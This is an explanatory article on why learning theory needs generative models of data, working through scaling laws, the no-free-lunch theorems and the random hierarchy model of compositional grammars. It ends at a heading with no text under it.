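# Generative models of natural data in the theory of learning

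## Why a theory of learning needs a model of the data

In the theory of machine learning, a generative model of data is an explicit random procedure that produces a dataset. A simple one might build sentences from a list of grammatical rules, choosing among the rules with fixed probabilities. Theorists can calculate the statistics of such a procedure's output, which nobody can do exactly for internet text or a large collection of photographs. Trained networks that write text or draw images are also called generative models, but here the term means the procedure that supplies the training data.

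Theorists use generative models of data to explain what neural networks learn and how much data they need to learn it. A neural network is a function with a large number N of adjustable parameters. Training sets these parameters by gradient descent, which measures the error of the network's predictions on some examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The network together with its training procedure is the learner. Its average error on the training examples is the training loss, and its average error on fresh examples from the same source is the test loss. The two can differ greatly because a large network can fit even randomly labelled examples perfectly and then do no better than chance on new ones. Language models predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and their usual loss is the negative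 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the token that followed. Text is never fully predictable, so even an ideal predictor has some loss. The excess loss is the test loss minus that minimum.

A learning curve shows the test loss as a function of the number P of training examples. For large networks, the excess loss falls roughly as P^(−β), a power law with a scaling exponent β. Halving the excess loss then takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, which is 4 times as much if β is 0.5 and 1,024 times as much if β is 0.1. Similar power laws, known together as scaling laws, relate the loss to the number of parameters and to the amount of computation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a position paper by fourteen theorists, that the field still does not know why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent.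 Researchers usually suspect that the structure of the data is responsible.

### Learning without assumptions

The reason for suspecting the data is partly mathematical. Suppose someone has to predict a yes-or-no event on three successive days, and may use the earlier days to predict the later ones. There are eight possible histories. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) counts the errors in an example of this size, about a daily bowl of oatmeal. Any prediction method is right every day in exactly one history, wrong every day in exactly one other, wrong once in three histories, and wrong twice in the other three. If all eight histories are equally probable, the expected error rate is 1/2 for every method. Earlier days don't help, because whatever has happened so far, half of the histories still possible continue with a yes and half with a no.

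Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that, averaged over all ways of attaching two labels to a set of inputs, every method of learning from labelled examples scores exactly 50% on the inputs outside its training set. Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing whichever method does best on held-out examples. The theorem implies that "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst, does better than cross-validation on as many problems as it does worse. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David later proved a version that doesn't average over problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) summarises it as showing that for every learner there is some task on which that learner probably does badly while another learner gets everything right.

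The common objection to the no-free-lunch theorem is that it uses the wrong average. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that, in the proof, every distribution on which a classifier performs well has an "inverse" on which it performs badly, and the theorem gives both the same weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption absurd for any real situation, since the world is "massively structured". That seems right, so the theorem does not make learning hopeless in practice. But if networks succeed because the world has structure, an explanation of their success has to state what that structure is. An explanation that never mentions the data would apply equally well to data on which the same networks fail.

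### The price of an arbitrary function

It helps to see how expensive the absence of structure is. Take inputs that consist of d yes-or-no features, so that there are 2^d possible inputs, and let a coin toss decide the label of each one. A learner that has received P distinct labelled inputs knows those labels and can only guess the rest, so its expected error over all inputs is (1 − P/2^d)/2. After half of the inputs the error is still 1/4, the figure that appears in the proof in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019). To bring the error down to 1% the learner needs 98% of all inputs:

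| Features d | Possible inputs | Distinct examples needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,004 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.03 million |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 1.05 billion |

Each additional binary feature doubles the number of examples needed. This is the curse of dimensionality, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), a doctoral thesis in physics, describes how it also arises for continuous inputs. If P examples are scattered over a d-dimensional space, the typical distance between nearest neighbours shrinks only as P^(−1/d). A learner that can assume only that nearby inputs have similar outputs therefore has a scaling exponent of at most 1/d. Halving its error takes at least 2^d times as many examples: 4 times as many in two dimensions, about a thousand times as many in ten, and about 10^30 times as many in a hundred. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels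 has 3,072 dimensions, for which this factor has 925 digits. Networks nevertheless learn to classify images of this size from tens of thousands of examples.

So the images must have some regularity that the bound ignores, and Favero reviews the older candidates. One is smoothness. If the target function has m well-behaved derivatives, the exponent rises to m/d, but this helps much only when m is comparable with d, which he considers implausible. Another is that the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the space of all possible images, but estimates of that dimension for visual data still run to tens or hundreds. Simple methods that don't learn features can exploit both properties, yet they often do much worse than deep networks on real tasks, which suggests that deep networks are using something else.

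Favero's preferred candidate is composition, in which large things consist of smaller parts, which in turn consist of still smaller parts. For example, a function of four inputs has this form if it can be written g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)). An arbitrary yes-or-no function of 16 yes-or-no features needs a table with 65,536 entries, but a tree of 15 two-input functions over the same features needs only 60, 4 for each function. Deep networks can represent such compositional functions with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow networks can. Favero cautions that gradient descent may not find a compact solution even when one exists.

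### How a theorist uses a data model

The coin-toss labels were already a generative model of data, one with no structure, and the formula for the error was its learning curve. We can add structure by keeping d = 20, picking three of the twenty features at random, and labelling every input by a random one of the 256 possible yes-or-no functions of those three features. There are 1,140 ways to choose the features, so at most 291,840 different labellings are possible. A labelling that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs agrees with P random examples with probability below 0.99^P. The probability that any such labelling agrees with all P examples is therefore below 291,840 × 0.99^P, which falls below 0.05 at about P = 1,550. So a learner that searches the whole list and keeps any labelling consistent with 1,550 examples has an error of at most 1% with at least 95% probability. Without the structure,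 it needed about a million examples to reach that error.

Research papers follow the same steps with more realistic structure. The theorist chooses a property of real data, writes a procedure that generates data with that property, calculates the relevant statistics, derives a learning curve, and trains networks on the generated data to test the prediction. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) did this with the random hierarchy model, a family of grammars that generate each sequence from a hidden tree. They calculated how strongly distant tokens correlate and how many examples are needed to distinguish those correlations from sampling noise, which gave them a predicted exponent. They then trained networks on a fresh batch of 128 sequences at every step and compared the slopes of the learning curves with the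 prediction, repeating this for grammars with different numbers of symbols and rules.

A theory of this kind can fail in two ways. First, the derivation may be wrong about the synthetic data. Trained networks will then show a different exponent from the predicted one, or the exponent will not change as predicted when the theorist alters the procedure that generates the data. Repeating the comparison over several grammars is a much harder test than fitting one curve, since almost any single curve can be matched by adjusting a constant. Second, the derivation may be right but natural data may lack the assumed property, in which case the theory is mathematically correct but does not describe them. Simon and colleagues hold that the decisive test is to predict the exponents of real networks in advance from measurements of the dataset, the architecture and the optimizer (the variant of gradient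 descent). In their judgement, no framework yet does this robustly across realistic settings.

### The networks under test

Three families of network appear repeatedly in these experiments. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image or sequence, so each unit responds to a local patch, and a filter that learns to detect a pattern in one place can detect it anywhere. Units in later layers combine these patches into larger ones.

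A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time, updating an internal state of fixed size. Information from early in the sequence can affect a later prediction only if that state retains it.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes all positions of a sequence in parallel. In each layer, attention computes for every position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. Attention can use information from distant positions directly, but the design does not favour neighbouring tokens.

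### Regularities in natural data

Theorists build a fairly small set of properties into their procedures. The best known is Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word of a language has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed the law exactly, the most common word would make up about 9% of a text, and the 10,000th would appear about once every 114,000 words. A learner therefore sees a great many examples of a few words and hardly any of most. One model of scaling laws applies the same idea to skills, or "quanta", and assumes that networks acquire them in order of how often the data require them.

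Images also follow a power law. When photographs are decomposed into waves of different spatial frequency, the average power falls approximately as the inverse square of the frequency, so coarse variation dominates and finer detail contributes progressively less. Such a spectrum has no preferred scale. Simon and colleagues list power-law spectra among the properties common to many classes of images and sounds, along with sparsity (in a suitable description, most components are close to zero) and structure at many scales. Wavelets, a general-purpose mathematical tool, can analyse all of these signals.

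Of these properties, hierarchy has attracted the most elaborate models. In text, characters form words, words form phrases, and phrases form sentences. In images, edges form textures and textures form objects. We can compute word counts and spectra directly from the data, but the tree behind a sentence is a latent variable. It helps generate the data and never appears in it, so the evidence for it has to be indirect.

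The last regularity is that words and topics cluster in time. A rare name that has just occurred in a text is far more likely to occur again on the next page than its overall frequency would suggest. This burstiness is independent of Zipf's law, because shuffling the words of a novel destroys the clusters but leaves every word's frequency unchanged.

### Data or learner

Cagnetta and colleagues argue that a theory of learning should be mainly a theory of data. Scaling laws look remarkably consistent across subject areas and architectures, and if the phenomena behind them are truly universal, "they must reside in the data itself", because a learner can generalise only where there are patterns to discover. The premise about patterns is hard to dispute, but the inference has a gap. The networks all learn by some form of gradient descent, so a regularity common to all of them could come from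 the training method.

Simon and colleagues give evidence that architecture often matters less than one would expect. Convolutional networks and transformers perform similarly on vision tasks when trained with the same recipe and the same amounts of data and computation. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise whether they use a convolutional design or a transformer. Networks with different architectures also develop similar internal representations, although Simon and colleagues acknowledge recent work in which the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. They argue from the no-free-lunch theorems that deep learning must rely on features present in all the data on which it succeeds, and they list "What would a theory capable of capturing natural data look like?" as the second of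 ten open directions for the field. They want to know which small set of statistics networks use, whether that set differs between networks or between stages of training, and whether a model of a dataset with a few fitted parameters could capture it. Some critics want a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning, and Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both.

The opposing view holds that structure in the data matters only to the extent that a particular learner can use it. The no-free-lunch theorems support this view too. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product that measures how well the learner is aligned with the actual distribution of problems, so performance depends on both. In the example with three relevant features out of twenty, a learner that memorises its examples and guesses on every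 other input still has an error of 49.9% after 1,550 examples, though the structure is there in full. The kind of structure matters as well. If the label is the majority vote of the three features, each of them correlates with the label, and a learner that checks features one at a time soon finds all three. That learner finds nothing if the label records whether an odd number of the three are present, because no single feature then carries any information about the label. The two cases are equally easy for the learner that runs through the whole list.

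Results on actual architectures support the same conclusion. Favero analysed convolutional networks so wide that their parameters barely move from their random starting values. These networks escaped the curse of dimensionality when the target depended only on small local patches. But when a deep convolutional network of matching architecture generated the target, the number of examples required still grew exponentially with the dimension. Cagnetta and colleagues, who had attributed universality to the data, found that convolutional networks and transformers have different exponents on the same grammars. If architectures changed only a constant factor, the data alone could still determine the slope, but a change in the exponent is harder to reconcile with the view that data alone explain scaling.

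Some of these authors connect the question to AI safety. Simon and colleagues argue that it is difficult to regulate a technology without a clear description of it, and that a theory identifying the relevant variables would help with oversight and control. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the link to data directly. Most current methods for making AI systems do what people intend, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or on human preferences, work by changing the data distribution, and two networks with the same training loss may still behave differently in new situations. The paper also uses a result about Bayesian inference. With P training examples, a solution with loss ℓ and complexity λ has a score of P·ℓ + λ·log P to leading order, and the solution with the lowest score is favoured. If the intended solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and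 a complexity higher by 10, the simpler, less accurate solution is favoured until P reaches about 9,100. The paper warns that the simpler solution may be dangerous, even where the data specify the intended one correctly. It accepts that gradient descent does not necessarily find the solutions that Bayesian inference favours. It also discusses the objections that this kind of understanding may be unnecessary for alignment or out of reach, and answers that difficulty does not make the work less necessary.

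## Random hierarchical grammars and the number of examples needed to learn them

If deep networks succeed by exploiting composition, as Favero suggests, the next question is how many examples they need to learn a compositional task. Theorists can calculate that number for the random hierarchy model (RHM), in which a grammar with randomly drawn rules generates each input from a class label through a tree of fixed shape.

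### Earlier work on composition and trees

Much of the earlier theory concerned how large a network must be to represent a compositional function. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, the MIT theorist Tomaso Poggio and colleagues (2025) restate a result that Poggio and others published in 2017. To approximate a function of d inputs to within an error ε, a network with a single hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters in the worst case. If the function is a composition of small functions, a deep network whose connections copy that composition needs only about d·ε^(−2). For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the shallow network needs ten billion parameters and the deep one a thousand.

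Danhofer and colleagues call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it can be built from smaller functions that each depend on only a few variables, where the number of smaller functions is at most polynomial in d. They prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this property, because such a calculation translates into a circuit of logic gates with a bounded number of inputs each.

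This result is so general that it can't explain learning by itself. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 that, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all small circuits from examples, even though those circuits are compositionally sparse. Danhofer and colleagues accept this, and write that our understanding of how networks find compositional solutions, rather than represent them, "remains comparatively underdeveloped". They leave open which compositional structures an algorithm can discover from data, and whether gradient descent can do so without hints such as worked intermediate steps.

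In 2016 Elchanan Mossel proposed models of data in which a label at the root of a tree generates the input level by level, and he proved that a class of deep algorithms recovers the label efficiently while a class of shallow ones does not. His result left open how these algorithms relate to networks trained by gradient descent, as Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. In 2018 Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed that an algorithm which inserts clustering steps into gradient descent can learn problems of this type. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, then assumed that the rules of the tree are random, which let them calculate the number of examples needed for learning.

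### Building a grammar

An RHM has five parameters: the number of classes n_c, the depth L, the branching factor s, the vocabulary size v and the number m of rules per symbol.

1. Set up n_c class labels and L separate vocabularies of v symbols, one for each level of the tree below the label.
2. For every label, draw m different strings of s symbols from the highest vocabulary. For every symbol of that vocabulary, draw m strings of s symbols from the next one down, and continue to the lowest vocabulary. No two symbols may share a string, and neither may two labels. These strings are the rules, and they stay fixed from now on.
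3. To generate an example, pick a label and replace it by one of its m strings, each with equal probability. Then replace every symbol in that string by one of its own m strings, and repeat until only symbols of the lowest vocabulary remain.

After L rounds of replacement, the input has d = s^L symbols. No two symbols can share a string, so m·v can be at most v^s, the number of possible strings of length s. The same rules apply at every position within a level.

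A grammar small enough to write out has two labels, depth 2, branching factor 2, three symbols per level and two rules per symbol:

| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| Label 1 | AB or CA |
| Label 2 | BB or AC |
| A | ab or ca |
| B | bb or ac |
| C | ba or cc |

Suppose the random choice gives label 1 and then CA. If C becomes ba and A becomes ca, the input is baca. Each example involves three replacements with two options each, so each label has 2³ = 8 possible inputs, and the grammar generates 16 of the 81 possible four-letter strings. In general, the number of inputs is n_c·m^((d−1)/(s−1)), which grows exponentially with the length d.

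The learner is trained on pairs of an input and its label, such as baca and 1, and has to classify inputs that were not in its training set. It never sees the latent variables A, B and C.

### Synonyms, and how to find them

Synonyms, the different strings that the same symbol generates, make the task difficult. The inputs baca and ccab both come from CA and have label 1, yet they differ at every position. The inputs abbb and abba differ only in the last letter but have different labels. A learner that assumes similar inputs have similar labels will therefore do badly. The older explanations of learnability don't help either. Cagnetta and colleagues note that the task is not smooth, because changing one input symbol can change the label. They also note that the label depends on all d positions, and that for some parameters the grammar generates every possible sequence, so the data need not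 lie on a low-dimensional surface.

But the pairs of letters carry some information about the label. In the small grammar, an input that starts with ba or cc always has label 1, one that starts with bb or ac always has label 2, and one that starts with ab or ca has each label half of the time. A learner can therefore sort the six pairs into three groups by counting how often each label occurs with each opening pair. These groups are the synonyms of C, B and A. If the learner replaces each pair by its group, the four letters become two symbols, and only four combinations remain to be matched with labels. In a deeper tree the learner repeats this step, and each round shortens the input by a factor of s.

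This works because the rules are random. A random draw of m strings for each symbol seldom spreads the strings evenly over the labels, so a given low-level string is usually somewhat more common under some labels than under others. Synonyms have the same label frequencies because they share a parent, while strings with different parents almost always have different frequencies.

### Deriving the number of examples

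The learner uses counting to estimate the probability of a given label when a given string of s lowest-level symbols stands at a given place in the input. If this probability were 1/n_c for every string, the learner would gain nothing from counting. To find how many examples are needed, Cagnetta and colleagues therefore compare the typical deviation from 1/n_c, which they call the signal, with the error in estimating it from P examples, which they call the noise.

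For the signal, follow the tree down from the label to the chosen place. This takes L successive choices among m strings, so there are m^L routes. Each route ends in one of the m·v strings that the grammar allows there, and an average string therefore lies at the end of m^L/(m·v) routes. Since the rules are random, the actual number varies. If the routes were independent, its relative fluctuation would be one over the square root of its mean, which gives

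signal ≈ (m^L/(m·v))^(−1/2).

For the noise, about P/(n_c·m·v) of the P examples have both the chosen label and the chosen string in the chosen place. An estimate from that many cases has a relative error of one over the square root of their number:

noise ≈ (P/(n_c·m·v))^(−1/2).

The two are equal when P/(n_c·m·v) = m^L/(m·v), that is, when

P = n_c·m^L.

The vocabulary size cancels out, because a larger vocabulary dilutes the routes and the examples by the same factor. The routes aren't really independent, since many of them use the same rules, but a longer calculation in the paper's appendix accounts for this and gives the same answer when m and n_c are large. Since d = s^L, we can write m^L as d^(ln m/ln s), so the number of examples grows as a power of the input length rather than exponentially.

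Take s = 2, L = 4, m = 4 and n_c = v = 16. The inputs then have 16 symbols and the formula gives 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096 examples. The grammar can generate 16 × 4¹⁵ inputs, about 17 billion, so the learner needs to see roughly one in four million. With 4,096 examples, each combination of a label, a pair and a place turns up about four times, so the estimated frequencies are off by around a half in relative terms. The true frequencies also differ from 1/16 by about a half, typically lying between 3% and 9%, so at this point the differences between strings start to show through the noise. Other depths, with the remaining parameters unchanged, give:

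| Depth L | Input length | Examples needed | Inputs the grammar can generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,024 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,096 | about 17 billion |
| 5 | 32 | 16,384 | about 7 × 10¹⁹ |

Each doubling of the length multiplies the number of examples by 4, whereas the number of possible inputs roughly squares.

The argument so far relies on counting, and it isn't obvious that a network trained by gradient descent counts anything. Cagnetta and colleagues show that it does in a simple case, a network with one hidden layer that receives only the first string of each input. After one step of gradient descent, the change in each hidden unit's response to a string is a weighted sum, over the labels, of the number of times the string occurred with that label minus the number expected by chance. With enough examples, synonyms have equal counts, so the hidden units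 respond to them identically. A convolutional network could pool the counts from all places in the input, but in the one-step calculation this doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, because pooling reduces the signal by the same factor as the noise.

### What trained networks do

To test the formula, Cagnetta and colleagues trained all layers of convolutional networks together by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The networks had L + 1 layers, with non-overlapping filters that covered s symbols at a time, so each layer could in principle undo one level of the tree. The researchers averaged the results over ten random grammars and initialisations. As P increased, the test error stayed near the level of random guessing and then dropped steeply. They defined the sample complexity as the smallest P for which the error was below a tenth of the random-guessing error.

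The measured values followed n_c·m^L closely in several series of experiments. One series kept n_c, m and v equal and varied them together with the depth. Another kept m below v, and a third varied only the number of classes, with v = 256 and m = 23. The vocabulary size made no difference on its own, as predicted. The threshold of a tenth is arbitrary and affects the constant factor, so the agreement on how the values depend on n_c, m and L is more impressive. Deep fully connected networks, whose architecture doesn't indicate which symbols belong together, also learned the task. For s = 2 they needed about 2^L times as many examples, a factor equal to the input length. In the worked case this would be about 65,000. The growth with d is still polynomial.

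Cagnetta and colleagues also tested whether the networks solve the task by grouping synonyms. They replaced every lowest-level string in an input with a random synonym and measured the mean squared change in a layer's activations. They divided this by the mean squared difference between the layer's activations for two unrelated inputs to get the synonymic sensitivity. It is 1 if replacing synonyms changes the activations as much as replacing the whole input, and 0 if the activations are identical for all synonyms, which is called synonymic invariance. The measure also applies to synonyms at higher levels of the tree.

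The sensitivity of the second layer fell from high to low as P increased, at a different point for each grammar, but the curves for grammars of different depth and vocabulary collapsed onto one another when plotted against P/(n_c·m^L). The networks therefore became invariant to synonyms at the same training set size at which they began to classify correctly. In a grammar of depth 3, invariance to the lowest-level synonyms appeared from the second layer on, and invariance at each higher level appeared one layer further up, all at about the same P. That makes sense if the lowest level is the hardest to learn, because its strings are furthest from the label and correlate with it most weakly. A training set large enough for the lowest level would then be large enough for the rest.

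The first of three further experiments replaced the deep network with a fully connected network with a single hidden layer. This network needed a fixed proportion of all possible inputs, whatever the vocabulary size v, to bring its error down to 70% of the guessing level. The inputs were four symbols long, so there were v⁴ of them, while deep networks need about v³ examples for these grammars. The experiment therefore shows that the number of examples needed grows faster with vocabulary size for shallow networks than for deep ones. The claim that it grows exponentially with input length for shallow networks is an extrapolation, because the experiment used only one length.

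Extremely wide deep convolutional networks of the kind Favero analysed, whose parameters barely move in training, also failed. In this "lazy" regime a network is equivalent to a kernel method, which classifies a new input by comparing it with the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity. Cagnetta and colleagues computed this kernel exactly for grammars of depth 2. With few examples it did as well as the ordinary network, since it can also use local correlations with the label. But its error never approached zero, even when the training set contained nearly all possible inputs. Depth and a matching architecture are evidently not enough if the network can't build new features.

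In the most informative experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the ordinary deep network but changed the data. They built grammars that have the same kind of tree but make every low-level string equally common under every label. The smallest of these, with m = v = n_c = 2, is the parity problem, the same odd-or-even labelling that a learner checking features one at a time cannot learn. Even after training on more than 90% of all inputs, networks with the right depth and filters did little better than guessing, especially for v above 2. These grammars are as compositional as any other RHM and satisfy the definition of compositional sparsity, so the RHM's learnability must come from combining hierarchy with correlations between the label and small pieces of the input.

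The number of examples needed, n_c·m^L, depends partly on the learning algorithm. A layer-by-layer method similar to that of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, which alternates one gradient step with clustering, compares the label frequencies of two strings across all classes at once. For grammars that use every possible string, Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that this method needs only √n_c·m^L examples, which is a quarter as many when there are 16 classes. Simulations of grammars of depth 3 supported the calculation. They left open whether ordinary training of all layers together can do as well.

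### A proof for layer-by-layer training

The simulations and the signal-to-noise argument strongly suggested, but did not prove, that deep networks learn the RHM efficiently. In 2026, Ren and colleagues proved that gradient descent can train an L-layer convolutional network to learn an RHM from about m^L examples, up to factors that grow more slowly. The required network width and number of training steps are polynomial in the same quantities.

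They train the network one layer at a time, rather than all at once as is usual, starting with the layer that reads the input and using fresh examples for each. In each layer, a fixed part uses random sine and cosine functions to convert a block of s symbols into a long vector, so that two versions of the same block get nearly the same vector and two different blocks get nearly orthogonal ones. Gradient descent then adjusts a trainable matrix to predict the label from the first block alone, ignoring the layers above. This is a least-squares problem with a penalty on large weights, so it has a single best solution, which gradient descent reliably reaches.

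After this step, the layer's normalised output for a block is approximately the list of label probabilities given that block. Synonyms have the same list, so the next layer receives nearly the same input for all of them, and its fixed part merges them. Ren and colleagues then freeze the layer and train the next. The proof shows that small errors in the lower layers do not grow on the way up, because the accuracy required of one layer depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of the layer above. The number of examples needed falls by a factor of m with each step towards the label, which fits the finding that networks learn all levels at the same training set size.

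Ren and colleagues assume that the branching factor is known, so that the network can cut the input into the right blocks, and they leave an unknown tree shape as an open problem. The grammar must have no shared strings and the same number of equally likely rules for each symbol. No permitted block may be too rare, and the label probabilities of any two blocks that are not synonyms must differ by a minimum amount. The theorem doesn't require random rules, but they verify the last condition for rules drawn at random with every symbol equally common in first position, and only when m and v grow like the logarithm of the input length.

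The theorem is also loose for small grammars. Its bound includes the factor v²·m²·s·L, which is 32,768 in the worked case above. Even with all constants and logarithms set to 1, the bound would be about 8 million examples. This is about 2,000 times what the formula n_c·m^L gives, though still a tiny fraction of 17 billion. The theorem also covers only the success of deep networks. Ren and colleagues conjecture that shallow networks fail, citing numerical results and heuristic arguments.

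### How realistic the assumptions are

The fixed tree is probably the least natural part of the model. In an RHM with s = 2, the third and fourth symbols always form a unit, and so do the first eight symbols of sixteen. Sentences, however, have trees of many shapes, and a face can appear anywhere in a photograph. In the small grammar, the letters ba stand for C at the start of an input, but in abac they fall across the boundary between ab and ac and stand for nothing. The convolutional networks in the experiments avoided this problem because their filters already had the right size and position. The fully connected networks learned without this help, though they needed more examples, and every unit still appeared in the same place in each of their inputs.

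The ban on shared strings lets a learner work upwards from the smallest pieces without looking at their context. Suppose B could produce ab where it now produces ac, so that ab might come from A or from B. Inputs that start with ab would then have label 1 a third of the time, compared with half the time for ca, the other string of A, and never for bb, the other string of B. The counting procedure would put ab in a group of its own, and the learner would have to look at the rest of the input to decide between A and B. Many words and phrases in natural language are ambiguous in this way, and neither the formula nor the theorem covers them.

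The error drops so suddenly because the rules are equally probable. All the strings at a level are then about equally common, so the learner can identify them at about the same time, and the learning curve is a step rather than the power law that large networks show on real data. Cagnetta and colleagues expected unequal frequencies to produce several characteristic training set sizes, and some of them later worked out learning curves for features with power-law frequencies.

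The whole result depends on a correlation between small pieces and labels. This is somewhat plausible, since whiskers are more common in pictures of cats than in pictures of lorries, but it is an assumption about the world and doesn't follow from composition. Cagnetta and colleagues roughly compared the formula with real images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 10 classes, and with L = 3 and m between 5 and 15 the formula gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need on that dataset. They chose these values of m and L because they seemed reasonable, without measuring them. With L = 4 and m = 15 the formula would give half a million, several times the size of the dataset, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model describes images.

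The classification task also assumes that every input has a label. Ordinary text has no labels, so a language model has to infer the hidden tree from which tokens occur together.

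## How predicting the next token reveals the hidden tree

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, adapted the random hierarchy model to sequences without labels. The rules work as before, but the root of the tree is now one of v equally probable symbols. The learner never sees the root and must predict the last token of each sequence from all the tokens before it.

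### Finding synonyms without labels

The small grammar of the previous section shows why this can work. Without the labels, it produces the upper strings AB, CA, BB and AC with equal probability. Consider all the inputs that begin with ab. Their first pair comes from A, so the second pair comes from B or C, each half of the time, and the last letter is c in half of the inputs. The same holds for inputs that begin with ca, which also comes from A. The other opening pairs give different frequencies:

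| Opening pair | Latent symbol | Last letter a | Last letter b | Last letter c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab or ca | A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| bb or ac | B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ba or cc | C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A learner that tabulates the last letters that occur with each opening pair therefore finds the same three groups of synonyms that the labels revealed earlier. This works in any RHM because the choice among a symbol's strings affects nothing outside the string, so synonyms have exactly the same statistical relation to every other token in the sequence.

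The learner can discover this way that AB, CA, BB and AC are the permitted combinations, but nothing in the unlabelled data shows that AB and CA share a root. The method also works only if some strings are absent. The grammar permits a fraction f = m/v^(s−1) of all possible strings, which is 2/3 in the small grammar. If f were 1, every sequence would be equally probable and the context would carry no information about the last token.

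### How correlations weaken with distance in the tree

The correlation between token μ at one position and token ν at another is the probability of finding both, minus the product of their separate probabilities. It is positive for some pairs and negative for others, so theorists measure its strength by its variance over random grammars.

When s = 2, the grammar permits a given pair of siblings (tokens in the same string under one parent) with probability f. A permitted pair occurs with probability of about 1/(v·m), and a forbidden pair never occurs, so the variance of the pair's probability is f(1−f)/(v·m)². Since f = m/v, this equals (1−f)/(v³·m).

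Now let r be the number of rules on the path through the tree from one token to the other. It is 1 for siblings. For tokens whose parents are siblings it is 3, since the path goes up through one rule, across a second and down through a third. Each extra rule averages over m random strings and so divides the variance by m. For large v and m this gives

variance of the correlation ≈ (1−f)/(v³·m^r),

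which falls exponentially with distance in the tree.

Each time the distance between two tokens along the sequence grows by a factor of s, the path between them through the tree gains only two rules. The correlation therefore stays constant over a range of positions and then drops, and the heights of these plateaus follow a power law in the distance. With s = 2 and m = 4, the typical correlation falls by a factor of 4 each time the distance doubles. Correlations in real text also fall roughly as a power of the distance, but without plateaus.

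### The threshold for each level

A learner with P sequences can only estimate these correlations. A particular pair of tokens has a probability of about 1/v², so sampling noise gives the estimate a variance of about 1/(v²·P). Signal and noise are equal when

P = v·m^r/(1−f).

To reconstruct latent symbols, the learner has to correlate the last token with whole strings of s tokens instead of single tokens. A given string is m times rarer than a given token, and Cagnetta and Wyart show that this reduces the signal variance and the noise variance by the same factor, so the condition doesn't change. The nearest complete string outside the last token's own is at r = 3. If the common ancestor is one level higher, r is 5, and so on. The number of examples needed to reach level ℓ of the tree is therefore

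P_ℓ = v·m^(2ℓ+1)/(1−f).

Apart from the factor 1−f, this is the number of ways to generate two distant pieces of a sequence. There are v choices for their common ancestor, m for its rule, and m² for each generation below, because there are two branches. The higher latent symbols above a distant string are closer to the last token than the string, so they correlate more strongly with that token, and data that suffice for the string also suffice for them.

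For v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2, f is 1/4. The thresholds are about 1,365 examples for the first level, 21,800 for the second and 350,000 for the third. Setting ℓ = 0 gives 85 examples for learning how the last token depends on its sibling. In the classification task, the lowest strings were the hardest to learn, and the network learned all levels together. A learner that predicts the last token instead learns how it depends on its near neighbours first and on the upper levels much later, because the last token is at the bottom of the tree.

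### Why counting is so much more expensive

The traditional way to predict a token is to count n-grams, strings of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram model records how often each token followed each string of n−1 tokens, so it can predict the next token only after a string it has seen before. In an RHM, a latent symbol that spans n tokens generates m^((n−1)/(s−1)) different strings, so the number of strings the model must see grows exponentially with the length of the context.

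A learner that knows the latent symbols has far less to keep track of. With s = 2, the prediction of the last token in a 16-token sequence depends on its sibling token and three latent symbols, which summarise the pair before the sibling, the four tokens before that pair and the first eight tokens. The table compares the two strategies for the grammar with v = 16 and m = 4. It also shows the average number of tokens that remain possible at the last position when the learner uses the whole window.

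| Window, including the last token | Examples needed via the tree | Distinct strings to count | Possible last tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 64 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 1,365 | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 21,845 | 262,144 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 349,525 | about 17 billion | 1.3 |

Counting works as well as using the tree for windows of two or four tokens, but for windows of 16 tokens it needs about 49,000 times as many examples.

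*What's in a Tree* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside the RHM. It introduces "tree-grams", which predict the next token by repeatedly merging neighbouring tokens in a tree, and trains them on 529 million tokens of TinyStories, a synthetic corpus of simple stories. Up to a window of about 8 tokens, the tree-grams matched the best estimate of the lowest achievable loss. At longer windows, they did much better than the counting methods but worse than deep transformers, possibly because the training procedure for tree-grams is still poor. These results also support the claim that merging is more efficient than counting. They are weaker evidence that stories have a hidden tree, since the learned merges need not correspond to phrases.

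### From a staircase to a power law

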